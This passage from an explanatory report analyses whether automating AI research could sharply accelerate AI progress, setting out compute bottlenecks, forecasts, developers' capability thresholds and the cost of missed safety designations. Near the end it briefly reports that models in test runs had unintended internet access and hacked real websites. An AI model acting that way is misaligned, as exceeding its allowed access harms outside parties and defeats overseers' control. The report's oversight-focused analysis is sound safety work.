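Their paper also suggests another way to estimate the gain, which gives a similar answer. Data on the value of better models imply that improving a model by one point is worth as much as running about 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. If AI inference makes up a tenth of research spending, a point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. For a point to add 15%, inference would have to make up at least half of research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues think its share is still low. However, the data date from 2023,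 before coding agents.

Both methods could miss a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise once models can do real research work. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points raised staff productivity by 19%. Correcting for compute reduces that to 6%, which is still below the usual threshold but close to the lowest one in the table.

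The index may also be a poor guide to how useful a model is for research. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score highest on it, but Hong found that neither model's work met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### What holds research back today?

When agents work alone, poor judgment seems to limit them more than compute does. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, both main runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. A larger budget would hardly have helped, because the agents stopped early and didn't recognize that their work was inadequate.

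Extra AI labor also has diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed.

At the companies, people's time is a bottleneck too. Anthropic reports that code review has started to hold up its engineers, and that staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning.

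But compute is also scarce. On August 7, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra, then its newest model. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, though these may have been less valuable.

None of this gives a value for σ, because no company has published how its progress changes when it varies labor and compute separately. If judgment is the tighter limit now, a better model could ease that limit as soon as staff start using it. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as the other bottlenecks ease.

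## How fast could progress become, with compute fixed and with compute growing?

AI appears to have sped up research at Anthropic while people still did much of the work. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) asked what would happen once AI could do all of the research. They simulated a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and adds no more chips after that. In the simulation, nobody pauses the work to understand the new systems or check that they are safe.

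The outcome depends on four uncertain quantities, so Davidson and Houlden drew random combinations of them from these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel labor doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

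The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold rise in labor because experiments still need chips and many researchers get in one another's way. Five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and growing compute each account for half of AI progress, so they convert the average of 5 to a tenfold speed-up of software. A simple formula with σ = 1 gives 15 if labor and compute have equal weight, and 6 if compute has two-thirds of the weight. They settled on 8 partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

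Their r already allows for scarce experiments, so the threshold for acceleration is 1. They raised the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision to 4, for the same reasons as Forethought's earlier adjustment. They then lowered it to 1.7 to allow for a fixed stock of chips, and then to 1.2 because researchers will have used up more of the good ideas by 2030. The result is again close to 1. With two-thirds of the weight on compute and everything else at its median, r would be 0.8.

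The distance to the limits is the most speculative of the four. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and assume that a company needs 10^28 to train the first AI able to do all AI research. On these figures, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They expect room for at least another 10,000-fold gain after that, since a brain takes in little data for its size and much of that data has nothing to do with AI research. The total gain would be at least 100 million-fold, far more than any improvement in software efficiency seen so far.

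### How many years fit into one?

The simulation follows the Jones equation, except that r falls by the same small amount each time software doubles, reaching zero at the limit. An acceleration therefore always ends, and the question is how much progress happens before then.

One can work through the rules by hand, keeping the other three quantities at their medians:

| r at the start | What happens to the pace | AI progress in the first year |
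|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Slows from the beginning | About 1.4 years |
| 1.2 | Rises by about a third, then slows | About 4 years |
| 2.4 | Rises more than fiftyfold, then collapses near the limit | About 10 years |

In the middle row, most of the gain comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, and the feedback mainly keeps it from fading too soon. In the bottom row, software doubles about every five hours at its fastest. It is hard to see how a company could run experiments or train models that quickly, so the simulation probably exaggerates the most extreme cases.

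A "year of progress" here means a year of all AI progress at the recent pace, including the part that came from more compute. Because the simulated company adds no chips, its software has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. At the bottom of the range for the initial speed-up, software progress doubles, which only makes up for the lost growth in compute, so observers would see no faster progress overall.

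Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which training runs must shorten as progress accelerates, and another in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation:

| Version | At least 3 years of progress in one year | At least 10 years in one year | At least 3 years in four months | At least 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
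| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual start | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

Retraining makes almost no difference, partly because this version sets no minimum length for a training run. The gradual version gives more extreme results, probably because it starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement.

Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm. For scale, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT. Making ten years of progress in one requires both a high r and limits that are far away. Making thirty years of progress in one would require software to become about 10^30 times as efficient, or a new kind of AI that improves a great deal without such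 efficiency gains.

The upper end of these results is more doubtful than the lower end. The simulation sets σ at 1, so it leaves out the ceiling that a CES function imposes when σ is below 1. Many of the proposed ceilings would still allow the overall pace to triple, but not to rise thirtyfold. The simulation also starts from full automation, so the 57% is not the chance that progress will triple by any particular date.

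### What if the supply of chips keeps growing?

AI companies are unlikely to stop buying chips just as their models become able to do research. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and this growth changes what happens when the software feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

Suppose AI does all the research labor and σ is 1. More chips mean both more experiments and more AI researchers, while better software means only more researchers. If compute has weight α, research effort grows in proportion to K · A^(1−α), where K is the number of chips and A is software efficiency. Progress settles at a steady rate when

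g_A = r · [g_K + (1 − α) · g_A]

where g_A and g_K are the growth rates of software and chips. With r at 1, before any allowance for scarce experiments, software settles at these rates:

| Yearly growth in chips | Yearly software improvement, two-thirds weight on compute | Yearly software improvement, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fades toward zero | Fades toward zero |
| 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.3× |
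| 3.3× | 6× | 11× |

If software efficiency now triples every year, the bottom row shows a large and lasting speed-up, although progress does not accelerate forever. In the middle row, software eventually improves more slowly than it does today, even with full automation. In this model, even if skeptics are right that the software loop fades when compute is fixed, progress could stay above its old pace while companies keep adding chips.

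### Two weak loops can be enough together

The calculation above takes the growth of chips as given, but better models also bring in money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously already happening at AI companies.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out when feedback loops reinforce one another enough to make growth keep accelerating. These loops can be technological, with progress in one field speeding up research in others, or economic, with higher output paying for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of all the loops overcomes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop could do so.

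Suppose a company finds software improvements 0.8% faster when its software is 1% better, and 0.3% faster when it has 1% more chips. It can also buy 0.4% more chips when its software is 1% better, and 0.7% more when it has 1% more chips, because it can serve more customers.

If the company improves its software tenfold without adding chips, it finds improvements only 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as fast. The software's proportional growth rate therefore falls by 37%, and the software loop fades. The chip loop also fades, because with ten times the chips and the same software, the company buys new chips only 5 times as fast, which halves the growth rate of its chip stock.

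If software and chips both grow tenfold, the company finds software improvements 10^(0.8+0.3), or 12.6, times as fast and buys chips 10^(0.4+0.7), also 12.6, times as fast. Since the company has ten times as much of each, both growth rates are only 26% higher than at the start, but they keep rising. The dominant eigenvalue of Cunningham and colleagues' matrix is 1.1, just above the threshold of 1 for accelerating growth.

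In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. In reality, some limit would have to keep growth finite. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, a condition much like the one in Tadepalli's model.

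AI might speed up its own progress through hardware, both by helping to design better chips and by helping to produce more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that a feedback loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The chance that at least one loop, or some combination, could do so is therefore at least about 80%. The loops most likely to sustain themselves are probably also the slowest to start, because companies have to build factories and power plants. This is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their main calculation.

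### Chips, power and money

If the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, it would be almost 400 times as large after five years. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation of the longest worthwhile training run, spending has to grow about 2.4-fold a year to sustain that growth. An industry that began by spending 1% of the world's output on chips would need to spend all of it after little more than five years. Growth in chips would have to slow long before then, unless AI made the economy grow much faster or made chips much cheaper.

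There is little sign so far that AI is making the wider economy grow that fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Revenue at AI companies has grown much faster, around threefold a year. But these companies mostly fund their expansion with outside investment, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as customers' payments, and it could weaken quickly if those expectations change.

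Local opposition is another obstacle. Developers canceled at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026 because residents objected, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both training compute and human labor to slow, which would slow AI progress unless automated research made up for it. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and have generally expected faster progress than most forecasters.

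These limits are much less restrictive over the next year or two than over a decade. Companies have already ordered many of the chips they will use next year, so the economic loop is a weak reason to expect a sudden jump within months. But compute is already growing, and that growth could support a speed-up in the meantime.

### What forecasters are predicting

Published forecasts of an acceleration range from under 10% to well over half, largely because they concern different events.

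Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects AI progress to speed up if companies automate AI research, but gives only about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, meaning that the same capability would need 100,000 times less training compute. Ho's main reason for doubt is that compute bottlenecks will probably be strong. Ho estimates that software progress is tenfold a year, so a gain of this size would normally take five years. Davidson and Houlden assume that training efficiency has been growing only about fourfold a year, which would make the gain equal to about eight years of software progress, or four years of all AI progress.

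In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave a median of 8%. Effective compute combines software efficiency with the amount of training compute, so extra chips could contribute to the faster growth. Both groups answered before the steep rise in the use of coding agents in 2026.

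In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about ability, so such a system might still be slow or expensive to use.

The largest recent change in forecasts came from the AI Futures Project. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had hardly moved. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. They define this roughly as the point when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that it would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed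 development substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main new evidence was METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. They calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions in February, its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. These comparisons can both be right, because the first is about AI's contribution to research and the second is mostly about the results. Still, the November forecast depends heavily on one tentative estimate from one company.

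| Forecast | Event | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | At least 3 years of AI progress in one year from software alone | Full automation, fixed compute | 57% |
| Davidson and Houlden | At least 10 years in one year from software alone | Full automation, fixed compute | 18% |
| Forethought | Software feedback alone sustains an acceleration | Automated AI research | About 50% |
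| Ho, Epoch AI | 100,000-fold software progress in a year | Automated AI research | About 15% |
| METR's 2025 pilot, experts | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | None | 20% |
| METR's 2025 pilot, superforecasters | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | None | 8% |
| Clark | AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028 | None | 60% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" |
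| Lifland and colleagues | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |

One person could hold several of these views at once. Someone who thinks automated research has a 40% chance of arriving by 2029, and a 50% chance of tripling the pace of progress if it does, would put the chance of both at 20%, the same number as METR's experts. The 50% matches Forethought's figure only by coincidence, because Forethought's is the chance that progress sustains itself, and progress can triple without doing that. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't belong in the table because it is a share of simulation draws, not a forecast.

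### Faster at improving AI, but at what else?

None of these forecasts clearly distinguishes between narrow and broad acceleration. In a narrow acceleration, AI gets better at improving AI without an equal gain in its other abilities, while in a broad one those abilities also improve faster.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish software progress from progress in broad abilities by asking how strongly better software raises broad abilities, and whether that effect weakens as software improves. Suppose the software loops have a total strength of 1.1, so software progress accelerates, but each 1% improvement in software weakens its effect on broad abilities by 0.3%. After a tenfold improvement, software is improving 26% faster than at the start, but each further 1% improvement adds only half as much to broad abilities. Broad abilities are therefore improving 37% more slowly than at the start.

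The effect could weaken because some abilities need data that AI can't easily produce. A company can check automatically whether new code runs faster and use thousands of such checks to train a model, but it has no similar way to check whether a model gave good strategic advice. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to show up in software, games, mathematics and parts of computational chemistry, while messier fields lag behind.

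A narrow acceleration would also weaken the economic loop. Companies pay for chips with money from customers and investors, who mostly want models that are useful outside AI research. If better software stopped making models much more useful to them, the software loop might have to sustain itself with little new compute. Coding tools are an exception, because the same abilities help AI research and bring in revenue.

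METR's evidence from Anthropic doesn't show whether the acceleration is narrow or broad. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), explains that METR used an internal Anthropic index that combines many tests, most of which have clear goals and results that a computer can check. A narrow acceleration would appear first on such tasks. Scores on the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. Hong's finding that the newest models still fall short on Epoch AI's own work fits a narrow acceleration, but a single round of tests can't show whether models are improving at that kind of work faster or slower than before.

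An acceleration limited to some skills might spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system built only to raise benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Models trained with it might pick up messier skills quickly, without the large supply of checkable tasks that earlier models needed.

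## Would a large but bottlenecked speed-up count as crossing a developer's threshold?

Suppose AI can do most of a company's research, but a shortage of chips holds progress to 1.5 times its old pace. Whether the company has crossed a capability threshold depends on what the threshold measures. If it measures the speed of progress, it already accounts for bottlenecks, because a company that can't accelerate hasn't crossed it. If it measures what the model can do in place of people, the company may have crossed it with hardly any acceleration. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use both kinds of threshold.

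### The thresholds

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), restates the threshold from the company's policy as a doubling of the pace of progress. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has separate levels for acceleration and automation. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

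| Threshold | Definition | Measures | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Speed | Safeguards that Anthropic plans to have ready by then |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed | Security level 3 and a safety case |
| Google, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | Ability | Security level 4 and a safety case |
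| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help to staff | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Ability or speed | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

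Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. It worries most about a self-reinforcing acceleration that multiplies the effective scale of AI by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. A thousandfold gain from software alone requires about 6 times the normal pace if software efficiency normally triples each year, or 3 times if it grows tenfold, which is Ho's central estimate. The lowest ceiling calculated earlier, with two-thirds of the weight on compute, was 2.8 times the old pace. A company whose chips limited it to that pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and still fall short of the acceleration Anthropic worries about most.

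Anthropic plans to finish its safeguards by the time its models reach the threshold. Besides the logging, security projects and behavioral tests described at the start, it wants its own testers to become better at defeating Claude's safeguards than all participants in its public bug bounty program combined. In May, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of the security projects from May 15 to September 30 to free resources for another safety goal. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold, so some safeguards could have been late even if Anthropic had recognized this immediately.

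Google's security levels describe protections against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Level 3 may include controls that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 may add isolated storage and stronger protection for data centers. A safety case is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google requires one before releasing a model that has crossed either threshold and before high-risk uses inside the company, but not before developing the model further. It can also accept weaker security, for instance if other developers protect similar models no better. If Google decides that a model has crossed a threshold, a review therefore follows, but its outcome is uncertain.

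### What the companies have found

Anthropic reported in August that its models had not crossed the threshold. It said AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that models now score so high on the company's best task-based tests that the results reveal little.

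Anthropic also introduced a harder test, CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. It leaves out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its entire research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%.

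These scores are evidence about ability, while Anthropic's threshold is about speed. A score well below 85% is a good reason to think AI can't replace the staff, but AI can still double a project's speed by doing slightly more than half of the work. If the company is short of chips, even a score above 85% wouldn't show that progress had doubled.

Anthropic's general capability index has the opposite weakness. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on it, about a month of progress, despite its much better CoBench score. Anthropic may have specialized the model for internal work. An evaluator who watched only the general index would have had little reason to look for a change in the pace of research.

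The threshold also counts only acceleration that comes from AI. In METR's October estimates, AI's own contribution is about 1.8 times the old pace. On those figures, the overall pace of progress has doubled but Anthropic is still just below its threshold. METR's range is wide, though, so the company could also be far below the threshold or well past it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it also found that some components of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved. The first finding could be true because AI is weak or because something else limits progress, so it bears on Google's acceleration level but is little evidence about automation. Google gives no number for a "substantial" acceleration, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what evidence would change the finding.

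OpenAI's High level depends on how much AI helps researchers. The company's agents already run for more hours than its research staff work, but those hours don't measure whether the help matches a good engineer's. Deciding whether the level has been reached therefore requires judging the value of the agents' work.

A critique published in May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never defines a "superhuman" research scientist or the safeguards that the Critical level requires. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 system card. Outside evaluators would help most when a definition leaves this much to judgment, but they would also need a clearer one.

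### One model, several answers

Suppose a hypothetical company has AI that can do the work of every research team except the one that chooses research directions. Each copy of the AI costs about as much as the person it could replace. The company runs enough copies to have ten times as much research labor as before, but they take up a fifth of the chips it used for experiments, and it can't get more chips.

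With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the CES formula puts the speed of research at about 1.5 times the old pace if σ is 0.71 and 1.9 times if σ is 1. The same model at the same company then gets these results:

| Threshold | Has the company crossed it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, because progress is less than twice as fast |
| Google, acceleration | Unclear, because "substantially" has no number |
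| Google, automation | Yes if automating one team is enough, no if AI must be able to replace every team |
| OpenAI, High | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI, Critical | No, because the AI isn't superhuman and progress isn't five times as fast |

"Not reached" is correct under Anthropic's definition. Under Google's automation level, it would wrongly leave the model undesignated if the level requires only one automated team. Google's wording, "any team", could mean one team or every team, so two careful evaluators could agree about what the model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached the level.

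The choice of evidence can cause the same mistake. Google may use information about its own progress when it assesses both levels, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. This information is the most direct evidence for the acceleration level. But if a company is short of chips, slow progress is only weak evidence that a model is below the automation level, since the model may be able to do work that the company can't put to use.

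A definition based on ability can still depend on compute. Google's automation level requires AI to do the work at a similar cost to human researchers, and most of an AI researcher's cost comes from running it. If inference compute became very expensive, a model that could do all the work could still fail to meet the definition. A shortage of *experimental* compute would not have this effect.

Now suppose the invented company triples its chips, which takes a little under a year at the recent growth rate of the world's supply. It keeps the same model and runs the same number of copies, so nearly all the new chips go to experiments. At either value of σ, research is now slightly more than twice as fast as it would be with people alone using the larger stock of chips, which is enough to cross Anthropic's threshold.

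An evaluator could easily miss a crossing of this kind. Google does its main assessment before it first releases a new model, and repeats it when a later version is meaningfully more capable. Buying chips doesn't trigger either assessment, although Google may test more often if its rate of progress calls for it. Anthropic's risk reports cover a period of several months as well as particular models, so the company can regularly check whether its rate of progress has changed.

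The best argument for keeping a threshold based on ability is that the model could be stolen. The invented company's research speed reflects what the model does for its present owner, but a thief with far more chips could get a much larger acceleration from the same weights. Google justifies its stricter security at the automation level in a similar way, saying that someone with enough compute could use a stolen model to reach much more powerful capabilities in a short time. A company that judged such a model only by its own research speed might guard it too lightly, because a shortage of chips would keep that speed down.

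But a company that looked only for full automation could miss a large acceleration while people still did some of the work. OpenAI's Critical level avoids both problems in principle, because meeting either the ability condition or the speed condition is enough, but each is hard to meet. The speed condition also takes months to meet. If progress ran at five times the 2024 pace for three months, OpenAI would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

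A bottlenecked speed-up may also tempt a company to change its definition of the threshold. Mowshowitz expects developers to modify or ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act early when a model seems dangerous but hasn't crossed it. If a shortage of chips held a company to twice its old pace, the company could plausibly argue that the crossing was harmless, but that argument would weaken as more chips arrived.

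### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that this was enough to keep the risk low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the lowest answer employees could give in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, their estimates could have been anywhere from near zero to just under 50%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

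Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk could lower the results. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model required a higher safety level.

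METR also objected that the report overlooked acceleration short of full automation, and this objection would apply even if the survey were perfect. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyzes the results while people only choose the direction of research. The hypothetical company is in this position once it has tripled its chips. It would be correct to find that AI had not fully automated the company's research, even though the company would be working more than twice as fast as it could without AI.

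METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It recommended a better survey, and also tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending over time as evidence about speed.

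According to METR's appendix, METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft review in April. Anthropic told METR that the employee whose missing answer it had miscounted "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct its report and wrote a second version of the review that dropped the objection to the miscount but kept the criticisms of the survey's answer options and of the argument. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

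The threshold in the August report answers METR's objection to the argument, because a company can double its pace without automating everything. But reassurance from outside the company has become harder to find. Anthropic is keeping Model 2 for internal use, so there won't be the months of public use that helped persuade METR about Opus 4.6.

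## What does a missed designation cost under different bottlenecks?

The chip-starved company in the last example worked at 1.5 times its old pace. A missed designation there would probably do less harm than one at a company working five times as fast. How much less depends on how long the error lasts, whether the pace changes in the meantime, and how dangerous the new capabilities are. A simple way to combine these is:

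cost = (extra progress before anyone finds the error) × (harm of making that progress without the missing safeguards)

Extra progress is the progress the company makes beyond what it would have made at its old pace, which is the pace its precautions are based on. This definition and the calculations that use it are illustrations rather than published estimates, though parts of them resemble published models.

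At a constant speed m, an error that lasts D years allows (m − 1) · D years of extra progress. Over six months:

| Speed of progress | Progress in six months | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 years | 0.25 years |
| 2.4 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 5.7 | 2.85 years | 2.35 years |

Ten times the research labor raises the pace of progress to 2.4 times the old pace when σ is 0.71 and labor and compute matter equally. Under the same assumptions, the ceiling is 5.7 times. The fastest company works less than four times as fast as the slowest but makes over nine times as much extra progress, because most of the slowest company's progress would have happened anyway. A missed designation at 1.5 times the old pace would have to last almost five years to allow as much extra progress as one lasting six months at 5.7 times.

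### Harm per year of progress

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the danger of running a model as a risk per month and the danger of building a stronger one as a risk per unit of capability gained.

The cost formula covers only the risk that comes with new capability. If the missing safeguard is protection against theft of the model's weights, or a log that would reveal misbehaving AI agents, every month without it is risky, and a bottleneck that slows research doesn't reduce that risk.

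The harm also depends on how capable the models already are. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best experts at nearly everything. Research speeds up as the models improve, so under Gan's equations a company makes about 4% of the progress between these two levels in the first three months and half of it in the last three. Gan assumes three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. If that is roughly right, a three-month error could be almost harmless at the start of the period but disastrous at the end.

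Delaying safety work adds to the harm. In the same scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later model by almost two-thirds, so a company that lost a year of it would face nearly three times the danger at each level of capability. Gan's numbers are based on assumptions and the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements.

### When the speed changes

If each advance makes the next one faster or slower, the speed of progress changes while the error lasts. A simple equation for this is:

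dx/dt = s · e^(c·x)

Here x is the progress made since the error began, measured in years at the old pace, t is calendar time in years, s is the starting speed, and c is the strength of the feedback from progress to research speed. Each year's worth of progress multiplies the speed by 1.65 at c = 0.5 and by 0.61 at c = −0.5, and leaves it unchanged at c = 0. The solution is x = −ln(1 − c·s·t)/c, or s·t when c is zero.

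These values of c are within the range of expert disagreement. A c of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 1.8, and a c of −0.5 to an r of about 0.7, if AI does all the research, a year of progress at the old pace triples software efficiency, and parallel work carries no penalty. Forethought's best guess, that software must double five times before the pace doubles, corresponds to a c of about 0.2. Gan also models research speed as rising exponentially with capability, but adds growing compute.

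With a starting speed of 2.4, the table shows total progress in years, with the extra progress in brackets:

| Delay before anyone finds the error | Fading (c = −0.5) | Steady (c = 0) | Accelerating (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 (0.27) | 0.6 (0.35) | 0.7 (0.46) |
| 6 months | 0.9 (0.44) | 1.2 (0.70) | 1.8 (1.33) |
| 9 months | 1.3 (0.53) | 1.8 (1.05) | 4.6 (3.86) |

The bottleneck matters more the later someone finds the missed designation. After three months, the accelerating company has made 1.7 times as much extra progress as the fading one, and after nine months, seven times as much.

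The fading case supports the skeptics. The company returns to its old pace after 14 months, with about seven months of extra progress. If it stays at that pace, the extra progress stops growing, however long the error lasts.

In the accelerating case, the company is working at 24 times its old pace after nine months. The equation gives infinite progress after ten months, so some limit would have to slow the company before then.

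### How long could an error last?

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. According to Mowshowitz, these reports cover events only until a month before publication. If a model crosses a threshold just after one report's cutoff date, about seven months could pass before the next report mentions it, and longer if that report also misses the crossing.

Anthropic took eleven months to notice a serious gap in its safeguards, according to rud.is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thinks the gap very probably caused no real-world harm, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it now considers other undiscovered problems more likely. Mowshowitz describes another late discovery, in which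 models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

A missed designation could be harder to spot than these safeguard failures, because a filter is either on or off, while estimates of a company's pace are as imprecise as METR's for Anthropic.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes an early warning based on the pace of software progress. A company would measure its progress every two months and respond if it had made as much progress within 18 months as it would in three years at the 2020–23 pace, and AI was plausibly the cause.

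That warning can come late because the 18 months include the slow early ones. A company that starts at its old pace and accelerates with c = 0.5 is already working at about 4.6 times that pace when it meets the condition. Forethought also suggests a shorter test, one year of progress in six months, for cases where AI is very likely the cause. The same company would meet that condition at 2.6 times its old pace. Forethought recognizes that measuring the pace fails when acceleration is sudden, so it also wants companies to test whether AI can do many research tasks by itself.

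### Does a cap make the error cheap?

Skeptics often argue that research can't go much faster than some ceiling, and infer that a missed designation can't do much harm. But a ceiling limits how fast progress goes, not how much of it accumulates. The table shows extra progress in the accelerating case, with no cap, with a cap of 5.7 times the old pace, and with a cap of 2.8, the lowest ceiling in the earlier tables with two-thirds of the weight on compute:

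| Delay | No cap | Cap of 5.7 | Cap of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 9 months | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 12 months | No limit | 3.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 18 months | No limit | 6.0 years | 2.7 years |

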